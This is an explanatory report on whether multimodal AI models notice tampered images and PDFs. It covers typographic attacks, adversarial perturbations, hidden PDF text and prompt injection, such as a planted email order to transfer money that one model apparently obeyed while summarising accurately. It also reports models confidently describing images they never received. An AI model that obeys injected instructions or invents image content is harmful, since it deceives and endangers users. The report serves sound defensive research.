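# Can Multimodal AI Models Tell When Their Images or Documents Have Been Tampered With?

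## How altered images and documents reach a model, and what noticing would mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are all built on VLMs, and people upload photographs, screenshots, invoices and PDFs and ask questions about them. The image or document a model receives often differs from what its author made. A phone blurs a photograph, a messaging app compresses it, and sometimes a person changes it to make the model give a particular answer or take a particular action. In this report, an alteration is any change, accidental or hostile, to an image or document between its original state and what the model receives.

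Researchers use different methods to measure three separate things: whether a VLM can detect an alteration, whether it then tells the user, and whether its uncertainty gives any warning. All three depend on the input the model receives, which is a sequence of vectors computed from the file.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. To let it handle images, developers attach a visual encoder that turns an image into embeddings too. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, describes the popular patch-based design. The encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches, say 16 by 16 pixels each. It flattens each patch into a row of numbers and multiplies that row by a learned matrix to get the patch's embedding. A transformer, the type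 of network that also underlies language models, then refines each embedding by mixing in information from the others, so that the embedding for a patch of brown fur also contains some information about the dog around it.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, converts an image into visual tokens. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patch representations. It then averages neighbouring representations to produce a 16 by 16 grid of 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. A final projection converts the tokens to the language model's input width.

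From there, the picture and the prompt form one sequence, and the architecture has no separate compartment for image input. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) writes the language model's input as [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ], where the p's are projected image embeddings and the e's are text embeddings of the same length. Every later text position can draw on any of the p's.

Commercial models follow the same scheme with other sizes. In Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for Claude, a patch is 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1000 by 1000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 visual tokens. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides a 1024 by 1024 image into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Two details in Anthropic's guide matter for tampering. Claude's newer models shrink a 3840 by 2160 screenshot to 2576 by 1449 before processing it, so the model doesn't get exactly the pixels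 a person inspects. Claude also receives no image metadata, such as the date, the camera model or any trace of editing software in the file's header. Without an untouched copy for comparison, a model has to rely on the pixels alone unless the user's message offers a clue.

The embeddings seem to partly explain why words in a picture would act on the model like words in a prompt. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million image captions through a language model, stored the internal vector for each word in its context, and then looked up which stored vectors were closest to each visual token. An AI judge found 68% of visual tokens interpretable this way, averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers examined. In the example they show of an image containing written words, the closest vectors belonged to exactly those words. That example comes from a single pairing of encoder and language model,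 and Krojer and colleagues did not test whether such representations drive the model's answers, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The behavioural evidence is firmer. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six VLMs an instruction only as an image of text, and all six followed it nearly every time. They then gave each model conflicting instructions, one typed and one in the image, such as "reply HELLO" and "reply GOODBYE". Across 21 pairs and 420 queries per model, the typed instruction prevailed on every model, by a factor of about 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 for Kimi-K2.6.

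Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to do as users ask. Developers carry out this stage almost entirely in text. In Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the success rate of malicious instructions from 2.4% to 69.0% when they came as text, but only from 0% to 4.8% when they came as images. Further training on harmless instructions presented as images made three open models more vulnerable to attacks through images, by 13 to 19 percentage points. The gap between text and images is therefore a by-product of current training data, and it will probably shrink as developers train models to operate computers from screenshots.

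Models may also write out less reasoning for images than for text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same questions in both forms. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems in text and 30.7% when the whole problem was an image. Misreading explains little of this gap. Most models instead skipped the working when given images, and their outputs were 8.6 to 85 times shorter. The paper did not study tampering, but a model that writes out less reasoning about an image leaves less text in which it might mention something odd.

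### Two readings of one PDF

A PDF is a set of drawing commands that specify which characters to put where, and in what font, size and colour. Software can get words out of it in two ways. It can render the page, producing the picture a person would see on screen, and have the model read that picture. Or it can extract the character codes, which make up the text layer, directly from the file.

Whether the model gets a file's text, images of its pages, or both depends on the provider and sometimes on a setting. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system turns each page into an image and supplies the extracted text with it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same approach for PDFs, but Word files and slides are supplied as text only. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini processes PDFs with what Google calls native vision and treats other document types as plain text.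 Anthropic also notes that one interface to Claude on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, extracts only text unless the developer turns on citations. A three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens as text only, compared with about 7,000 as text and images. The person who uploaded the file would have no obvious way of knowing which method was used.

A PDF's rendered page and text layer usually agree, but the format doesn't require them to. White text on a white background is invisible on the page but is still ordinary text in the file. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested common extraction tools on PDFs with deliberate mismatches. PyPDF and PDFMiner output all the hidden text that the paper classes as semantic injection, because they extract the text layer without checking whether a person could see it. LlamaParse had the fewest gaps, but it still had some.

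Extracted text can differ from the visible page even without hidden text. An extractor has to turn a two-dimensional page into a single sequence of words, which can attach a number in a table to the wrong label. A font can also draw one character while the file records another, so the page might show a 7 while the extractor returns a 1.

*CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes PDF Mirage, an attack older than chatbots that fed online services different content from what human readers saw. Some authors have since used the same mismatch to hide instructions to AI reviewers in conference papers. Office files are also vulnerable. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) found 31 ways in which the output of ten text extractors can differ from the visible document. Five attacks based on these differences misled all eight chat assistants and coding agents tested, and none of the five contained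 an instruction.

Whether a model can notice tampering depends heavily on how the document reaches it. A model that receives both the page image and the text layer can, at least in principle, spot a contradiction between them, but even a very capable model can't do this from the extracted text alone.

### Kinds of alteration

The mildest kind of alteration is ordinary degradation, which involves no attacker. The image is blurred, dark, compressed or low in resolution, like a photo of a parking sign taken at night from a moving car.

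A typographic attack puts misleading words in an image so that the model bases its answer on them rather than on what the image shows. For example, someone sticks a note reading "pear" on an apple, and the model, asked to name the fruit, answers "pear". The attacker needs no software or knowledge of the model.

To make an adversarial perturbation, an attacker computes a small change δ to the pixels of an image X, searching for the δ that pushes the model's output furthest from the truth or closest to an answer the attacker has chosen. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the usual constraint as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a small budget that keeps the change hard to see. If the norm is the largest single change and ε is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, no colour value in any pixel may change by more than 8. The model might then caption a photograph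 of a cat as a truck, even though the photograph looks untouched. VLMs are vulnerable to this partly because developers build them on existing visual encoders, so they inherit the encoders' known weaknesses.

An adversarial patch is a visible change confined to one region of an image, where the attacker can make it as strong as necessary. For example, a sticker of garish swirls could make the model report a teapot on whatever table the sticker lies on. A person would see the sticker but couldn't tell by looking at it how it affects the model.

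Prompt injection places instructions in material the model was only supposed to read, and the model treats them as instructions to itself. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user asks for a summary of a friendly email. Partway down, the email contains a fake marker for the end of the system's instructions, followed by an order to transfer $500 to a numbered account.

Finally, forged content is a false statement in a document that otherwise looks genuine, such as a receipt on which someone has changed $18 to $78. Nothing on the receipt addresses the model or interferes with its reading, so the model correctly reads the false amount.

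These kinds partly overlap. The sticky note and the fake bank order are both words in the input, but the note is a false claim about the scene and the order is an instruction to act. The Office attacks that contained no instruction are closer to forgery than to injection, although the forged version exists only in the text layer.

### Three questions with separate answers

Asking whether the model "was fooled" mixes three separate questions: whether the input is altered, whether the answer is reliable, and whether the model followed the alteration. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

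| Case | Is the input altered? | Is the answer reliable? | Did the model follow the alteration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred receipt; the model still reads the right total | Yes | Yes | There was nothing to follow |
| Clean photograph of a flock; the model miscounts the sheep | No | No | There was nothing to follow |
| Apple with a "pear" note; the model answers "pear" | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same apple; the model answers "tomato" | Yes | No | No |
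| Exam question on which someone has circled the right option; the model copies it | Yes | Right, but for a bad reason | Yes |
| Email with a planted bank order; the model writes an accurate summary and sends the money | Yes | Yes, as a summary | Yes |

The last row describes a realistic case. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on documents with planted instructions to call a software tool, and scored the attack separately from the user's own reading questions. When it received the documents as text, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made the tool call the attacker wanted for every pairing of reading task and attack goal. It also answered the user's questions correctly every time, so checking those answers would not have revealed the attack.

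The forged receipt poses a different problem. "$78" correctly gives the amount printed on the receipt but not the amount the customer paid, so whether the answer is reliable depends on which amount the user meant.

Researchers also need different evidence for each question. To know that an input was altered, they need the original or must have made the change themselves. To judge reliability, they need a true answer for comparison. To establish that the model followed the alteration, they generally run it on both the original and the altered copy and check whether its answer changes to the one the attacker wanted.

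Resistance means that the model does not give the answer, or take the action, that the alteration was meant to produce. The "tomato" answer counts as resistance even though it is wrong. Acknowledgment means that the model explicitly mentions the alteration in its answer or explanation. A model that answers "apple" when shown the apple with the note has resisted the alteration without acknowledging it, so the user never learns that somebody planted a note.

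### Where a warning could appear

If a model's processing registers that something is off, this could show up in several places. These places differ in who can read them and in which of the three questions they help answer.

The most useful form of noticing for an ordinary user is an unprompted remark, such as "the label says pear, but this looks like an apple". It requires no extra steps and can identify the problem, but the user gets it only if the model volunteers it.

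The next kind of noticing is answering a direct question, such as "has anyone edited this image?" The user must already be suspicious to ask, and a "yes" is informative only if the model answers "no" for unaltered images. Anthropic warns of a related limit: Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated and may be wrong if asked.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model gives in words or as a number when asked. It concerns how reliable the answer is and doesn't directly indicate tampering. Even on unaltered inputs, it is a weak signal of whether the answer is right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-o*, used it to separate right from wrong answers on three image benchmarks and got AUROCs of 0.54, 0.52 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence also barely changes when photographs are degraded.

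Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. A language model produces text one token at a time and assigns each token a probability. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these. If "seventy" has probability 0.9 and "eight" after it has 0.8, "seventy eight" has probability 0.72. Reading this signal requires an interface that exposes the probabilities. A high value means that the model strongly favours those words given the input, and a clearly legible "pear" may well produce one.

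Researchers can train a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict, for example, whether the answer is correct or whether the image has been perturbed. A probe could in principle pick up information that never appears in the model's text. It needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples to learn from, and it may fail on alterations unlike those examples.

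A consistency test needs no such access. It changes or removes part of the input, or samples several answers, and checks whether the answer stays the same. Uncertainty-o rotates, blurs or brightens the image, rephrases the question, groups the resulting answers by meaning, and computes the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If eight of ten answers are "stop sign" and two are "speed limit", the entropy is 0.50. The maximum, for ten different answers, is 2.30, so the normalised uncertainty is 0.22. On the same three benchmarks, the method reached AUROCs of 0.68, 0.64 and 0.66, which is better than stated confidence but still far from reliable.

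Those scores also come from unaltered inputs. The sticky note on the apple would probably still fool the model after a slight rotation, and then all ten answers would be "pear" and the measured uncertainty would be zero. A pixel perturbation that depends on exact values is more likely to break, unless the attacker knew about the test and optimised the perturbation to survive it. Researchers call that an adaptive attack, and a detector tested only on attacks designed without knowledge of it has been tested only on easier cases.

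### Calibration error and AUROC

Two measures recur in this literature, and they reward different things.

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. If a model gives 70% confidence to a hundred answers, about seventy of them should be right. The standard version, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its size, so a perfect score is zero. The formula is Σ (nᵢ/N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|, where bin i contains nᵢ of the N answers and has accuracy aᵢ and average confidence cᵢ.

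AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores. For confidence, the positive cases are correct answers and the negative cases are wrong ones.

Take five answers. Three are correct, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with 0.7 and 0.5. That makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The 0.9 and the 0.8 each beat both wrong answers, which gives four pairs in the right order. The 0.6 beats the 0.5 and loses to the 0.7. Five of six pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. (The average confidence is 0.70 and three in five answers are right, so with everything in a single bin the calibration error would be 0.10.)

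Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its calibration error is zero. But correct and wrong answers all get the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence can't help identify which answers are wrong.

Conversely, a model's confidence scores can be poorly calibrated but still separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right half the time, and gives 0.99 confidence to every correct answer and 0.97 to every wrong one. Its calibration error is 0.48, so a person reading the scores would be badly misled. But an automated check with a threshold of 0.98 would catch every mistake, and the AUROC is 1.

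The same calculation works for detecting tampering, with altered inputs as the positive cases. But an AUROC for correct answers and an AUROC for altered inputs measure different things, even when they come from the same score. Neither reflects how rare tampering is. Suppose one document in a thousand is altered, and a detector catches 90% of the altered documents while wrongly flagging 5% of the unaltered ones. It will raise more than fifty false alarms for each altered document it catches.

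## Blurred, dark and compressed photographs

When a photograph is only blurred, dark or compressed, the main question is whether the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, because nobody is trying to make the model give a particular wrong answer.

### Stated confidence and answer probability

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, three commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. They added noise, blur or JPEG compression to photographs at five strengths, then asked the models questions about them and for a confidence percentage with each answer. Confidence mostly stayed between 80 and 100% as accuracy fell, so calibration error grew with the damage. In one case, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After moderate noise was added, it reported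 nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

The models sometimes refused to answer, which improved their calibration because the refusals usually replaced bad guesses. They recognised blur as damage more often than they did noise. They sometimes mistook a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting, which means they had detected the dots but misidentified their cause.

Borszukovszki and colleagues had no access to the models' token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) used two open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, and could therefore compare the two kinds of confidence on the same answers. Each model has about 2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The test used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names for the dish. Ferdous degraded every photograph in six ways, at three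 strengths each. With the originals, this makes 19 conditions and 3,800 answers across the two models. Ferdous measured answer probability as the average probability of the answer's tokens, which, unlike their product, doesn't automatically shrink as answers get longer.

Qwen2-VL's mean stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table gives its results on the original photographs and at the strongest level of each degradation.

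| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 20° | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| JPEG compression, quality 7 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Except in severe low light, answer probability separates right from wrong answers well, and stated confidence mostly doesn't. But many of these figures rest on very few mistakes, with two or fewer in 11 of the 19 conditions. In the top row, an accuracy of 0.99 on 100 photographs means one wrong answer, so the AUROC of 0.92 means only that this answer scored lower than about 92% of the right ones. The gap is still large in the seven conditions with 5 to 13 errors, which provide better evidence. AUROC in those conditions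 was 0.85 to 0.97 for answer probability and 0.50 to 0.88 for stated confidence.

SmolVLM gave weaker results. It produced a readable confidence number in only one of fifteen pilot attempts, so Ferdous measured only its answer probability. The AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and several were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

Ferdous concludes that small models contain more information about their own errors than they express. The prompt may explain part of the gap, because it gave Qwen2-VL a sample reply with a confidence of 85, and the model stated about 90 nearly every time. Ferdous acknowledges that the template may have contributed and that tests on a single dataset of multiple-choice food questions can't establish how general the result is.

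Answer probability may not work equally well on all questions. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, studied an older model called BLIP. On questions like those in its training data, discarding the least confident 40% of answers left almost no errors. On a set of difficult questions about unaltered images, which they call adversarial, about 40% of the remaining answers were wrong even after they discarded the least confident half. Khan and Fu also tested whether BLIP's answers stayed the same when questions were rephrased. More consistent answers were more often right, but the relationship was weakest on the adversarial questions.

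### Severe darkness and fog

For the low-light row in the table, Ferdous cut the brightness of the photographs to 15% and added noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about what guessing among four options would give, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its answer probability by only 0.06. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, while its answer probability fell only from 0.94 to 0.84.

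Qwen2-VL's low AUROC on dark images is a less serious failure than its overconfidence. If a model can't make out the dish at all, it can only guess, and no confidence score could separate its correct guesses from its wrong ones. Qwen2-VL's confidence should still have dropped towards 0.25.

Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, a standard way to correct confidence scores. It replaces each score p with p′, where log(p′/(1 − p′)) = (1/T) × log(p/(1 − p)). It uses the same T for every score, fitted on examples with known answers. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it.

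On the original photographs, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was about 0.90, but it was right 99% of the time, so it was underconfident. The fitted temperature, T, was 0.50, which squares the odds, so a confidence of 0.90 (9 to 1) becomes 0.988 (81 to 1). This reduced calibration error on the originals from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same T raised confidence from 0.87 to about 0.98, although the model was right only 22% of the time, and calibration error rose from 0.650 to 0.756. No other T would have solved the problem, because temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it. It also keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC.

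The size of the collapse is uncertain. A follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), tested the same Qwen2-VL-2B on food photographs at the same darkness setting and found an accuracy of 0.60. Scoring may account for some of the difference. The follow-up gives credit for a bare dish name when the model ignores the requested format, whereas the earlier study extracted whatever came after the word "Answer:".

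The follow-up also suggests that larger models have a better signal. Ferdous compared 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, both compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. From the smaller model to the larger, average AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.98 for answer probability, but only from 0.61 to 0.69 for stated confidence. Ferdous then set a threshold on answer probability so that each model would answer on 90% of the original photographs, and used the same threshold for the degraded ones. The results show that a fixed threshold can work on degraded photographs, at least with a good enough model. In severe low light, the larger model answered on 39% of photographs and got all of them right. Under severe glare, the smaller model answered on 65% and got 18% of those wrong.

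Even in the darkest photographs, the larger model named 80% of the dishes correctly, so the test never reached the point where the model could see nothing. Fauzan and Surya (2026) reached that point in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* by adding simulated fog or murky water to as many as 1,000 photographs, reducing visibility in steps from 250 metres to about 2. Five open models of 2 to 5 billion parameters had to choose among four names for an object in a red box. Fog had little effect on accuracy down to a visibility of about 60 metres, but by 4 metres accuracy was close to chance.

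At 2 metres the models did no better than on a plain grey image. Yet for four of the five, answer probability averaged 0.68 to 0.84 and stated confidence 0.61 to 1.00. The fifth, SmolVLM2, had low answer probabilities even on clear photographs. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC of answer probability fell from 0.98 at 62 metres to 0.89 at 16 metres and 0.53 at 2 metres. Fauzan and Surya also told the model to state low confidence if the image was too unclear. In the densest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence then averaged 0.96, higher than without the instruction.

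ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, includes fog at five severities. Fauzan and Surya calculated that these correspond to visibilities of roughly 55 to 110 metres, where their models lost almost no accuracy. A developer who tested only at these severities could easily miss that a model is confidently wrong in thick fog.

### Predicting the damage in advance

A user with a folder of blurry scans might ask a model beforehand how accurately it will read them. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested such predictions with 27 open and 6 proprietary models. They showed each model two examples of a kind of visual task, such as counting objects or reading text, and asked what percentage of 100 similar questions it would answer correctly. When they compared tasks in pairs, the open models' predictions identified the harder task in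 52% of cases, about as often as a coin toss. The average accuracy of the other models identified it in 94% of cases, because tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for all of them.

That result is about kinds of task and doesn't apply to sharp versus blurred images. Kim and Moon tested degradation in a separate experiment, using blur, JPEG compression, noise and occlusion (grey rectangles covering part of the image). They gave each model three example questions with images at a given level of damage and asked it to predict its accuracy at that level. They then compared the predicted drop in accuracy from the mildest level with the actual drop.

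Of the 25 open models in this analysis, 24 predicted that blur would lower their accuracy by at least ten points, and 23 overestimated the drop. For occlusion, the numbers were 23 and 18. Many predicted that their accuracy would fall to zero, even though guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. Across the four degradations together, the average drop among the other models was closer to each model's actual drop than its own prediction was, for all 25 models.

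The best proprietary models came much closer. The predicted drops of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 2 and 3 points further from the truth than the other models' average, compared with 15 points for the open models. Kim and Moon ran nearly all models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so the results probably understate what current systems can do. They repeated part of the work on two open models with reasoning on, using lower resolution and more objects as the difficult conditions. The average error in predicted accuracy fell from 32 points to 9 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 37 to 29 for Gemma-4-31B.

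These errors are the opposite of those with the food photographs. Models tend to underestimate their accuracy on blurred images in general, but they are usually too confident when rating a single answer about a degraded image. The two results come from different models and prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models can detect blur and that doing so has little effect on the confidence they report for an individual answer.

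Answer probability again does somewhat better than stated confidence. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it which answers were right, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to its replies. To find out whether this signal reflects weaknesses particular to the model, they removed the difficulty that all models share. Let Rₐ be the other models' average accuracy on task a, yₐ the model's own accuracy, and pₐ its answer probability. They fitted two straight lines across the tasks:

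yₐ = α + βRₐ + eₐ

pₐ = α′ + β′Rₐ + dₐ

The leftover eₐ is positive where the model does better than expected from the other models' results, and dₐ is positive where its answer probability is higher than expected from those results. The score is the correlation between eₐ and dₐ. It is zero for any signal that only tracks what is hard for all models.

For the open models, this correlation averaged 0.26 for answer probability, 0.12 for predictions made in advance, and 0.13 for confidence stated right after each answer. For answer probability, it was 0.46 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Terra. Kim and Moon repeated this analysis for only one degradation, reduced resolution, where the correlation was 0.23 for answer probability and 0.13 for the predicted drop.

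These correlations are real but too weak to be very useful in practice. Kim and Moon also used answer probability to decide which tasks a model should hand to a stronger system first. On a scale where a random order scores 0 and the ideal order scores 1, this order scored 0.11 with five questions per task. Ordering the tasks by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

### An option to decline

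A model that detects blur without lowering its confidence might still report the blur if the question offers that answer. Fauzan and Surya repeated their fog test with a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". The four models whose confidence had stayed high in fog, out of five tested, chose this option for 1 to 4% of the clear photographs and 85 to 97% of those with 8 metres of visibility.

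How well the option works depends heavily on how the developer sets it up. When "I don't know" replaced the longer wording, Qwen3-VL-2B declined 53% of the time at 8 metres, down from 85%, although two other models hardly changed. SmolVLM2 chose the longer wording for 96% of the clear photographs, so its choice gave no warning.

The form of the question mattered even more. Fauzan and Surya also asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a bus, with "yes", "no" and "I cannot tell" as the options. At 8 metres, the four models declined at most 10% of these questions. Without the option to decline, they answered "no" to almost every question about a plain grey image. That answer is defensible if "no" means that no bus is visible, but a user would probably take it to mean that the object is something else.

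Declining is also appropriate when every part of the input is clear but the parts contradict one another. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models that accept video, sound and text together. All three channels originally showed the same thing, such as a barking dog. The researchers replaced one, two or all three with material about something else, then asked a question about the original subject, with an option to abstain. One intact channel is usually enough to answer, so human annotators abstained in fewer than 2% of cases when two channels were replaced, but in about 98% when all three were.

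On the synthetic half of the benchmark, the models abstained in 5 to 44% of cases when two channels were replaced and an answer was still available. When all three were replaced and no answer was available, they abstained in 15 to 81%. The models therefore responded to the conflict, but they abstained too often in the first condition and too rarely in the second. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced needless abstentions in most models, but it also reduced justified ones. With all three channels replaced, it lowered the average share of correct responses from 53% to 46%.

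Al Nazi and colleagues also report that the models stayed overconfident. With every channel replaced, VideoLLaMA2 abstained in only 15% of cases but averaged 73% confidence. Gemini 2.5 averaged 97%, but some of that confidence was justified. Confidence here is the probability of whichever option the model chose, including abstention, and Gemini 2.5 correctly abstained in 60% of cases.

### No image at all

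The most extreme degradation is a missing image, for example after a failed upload. This should be easy for a model to notice, since the input contains no visual tokens. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories and gave only the text to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described details of the missing image without expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions of the kind common in benchmark testing raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most models.

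Some of the invented findings could do harm. When asked to diagnose scans and skin photographs it had not been given, Gemini 3 Pro often reported serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model received the image. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy without any images, because the answer can often be inferred from the wording of the question.

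The framing of the request mattered here too. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when Asadi and colleagues told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when the question implied that an image was present. They interpret this as a more cautious mode of answering. If so, the model changes how it answers when told that the image is missing, even though it often doesn't mention this on its own.

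A separate check that doesn't depend on the VLM's own confidence can catch many of these cases before the user sees an answer. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on a set that included unrelated, blank and noisy images, and found that the models answered without relevant visual evidence in 57 to 75% of cases. Their detector compares parts of the image with the question using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. It withholds the answer if the match is poor, which cut the rate to 7.5%.

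Training can also teach a model to decline when its image is blank or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten models on questions paired with the right image, a blank image or a wrong image, and taught them to decline in the last two cases. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and to zero for blank images. The remaining errors came from genuine images of the right type that didn't match the question, such as another patient's X-ray. The trained models also declined some questions about good images.

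## Misleading words written on an image

A typographic attack adds a false word beside the evidence in a photograph but leaves that evidence in place, unlike blur or darkness, which remove it. The right answer and a wrong one are therefore often equally clear to the model.

### A word that outweighs the object

The attack appeared in 2021, shortly after OpenAI announced CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, a developer writes a short caption for each possible label, and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

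Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that a word written on an image could determine how CLIP classified it. When they overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A check for low confidence would have missed this error. The attack also works with handwriting. In an example that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

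OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, attributes the effect to neurons that respond to a concept in any form. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so dollar signs could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Another neuron responded to signs of digital alteration in images. OpenAI mentions this neuron only in passing and did not test whether it responds to typographic attacks.

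CLIP's encoder seems to represent the word and the object separately. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) added more specific captions to the usual list of labels, such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". This improved accuracy on 500 attacked photographs by 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one. The usual labels had given CLIP no way to indicate both the object and the word. But the specific captions contain the planted word, so whoever writes them must already have read it.

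### The attention heads that carry written words

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, looked for the parts of CLIP's image encoder through which the word gets in. They examined attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions. A head writes to position i the weighted sum

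oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is what the head extracts from patch j and Aᵢⱼ is the attention it gives that patch.

Liu and colleagues choose a random direction u in the head's output space. Let Vⱼ be the component of vⱼ along u, and Fᵢ the component of oᵢ along u. They then calculate how much Fᵢ would change if the head's raw attention score for patch j, sᵢⱼ, rose slightly:

∂Fᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (Vⱼ − Fᵢ)

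The result is large when the head already attends to the patch and the patch contains more of u than the head's weighted average. Liu and colleagues pasted the words onto the images, so they know which patches contain text. They average the positive values over the text patches to get T and over the other patches to get O, and score the head as T/(T + O). A head that responds equally to both kinds of patch scores 0.5, and one that responds only to text scores 1.

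They average this score over many random directions and images, and select the heads that score more than one standard deviation above the others in their layer. In one large CLIP model, ViT-H/14, this selects 15 heads. CLIP collects its summary of the image in a position called the class token. Liu and colleagues make the class token attend only to itself in the selected heads, so these heads pass it no information from the image patches.

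Across five CLIP models and four sets of attacked images, the method raised accuracy by 7.7 to 36.1 percentage points. On one set, ViT-H/14's accuracy went from 46.1% to 82.2%, and the share of its answers that named the written word fell from 53.3% to 17.2%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. The method also beat *Dyslexify* (2025), an earlier defence that also intervenes on attention heads, by an average of 6.1 points. Gains this large are good evidence that a small number of heads carry much of the written word's influence in CLIP.

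Full VLMs gained far less than CLIP. When Liu and colleagues switched off the selected heads in the encoders of seven VLMs, each model's average accuracy on attacked questions rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 points. They call these gains substantial, but they are small. One likely reason is that CLIP compresses the image into a single embedding, whereas a VLM's language model receives all the visual tokens and can pick up the word from any of them. Liu and colleagues may also have selected the wrong heads, because many VLMs lack a class token and they had to use the first visual token instead.

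### More persuasive text

Attackers can also use written arguments to mislead a VLM, because its language model can respond to an argument as well as a label. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, to write misleading text for pictures of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. To pass off an old Volkswagen as an Audi, for example, GPT-4V wrote about "re-imagining an old design for a modern era". The researchers printed the text on white strips above and below each picture so that it didn't cover any of the image. A random wrong label lowered GPT-4V's accuracy from 72.7% to 66.0%, while a wrong label with a supporting description lowered it to 31.8%.

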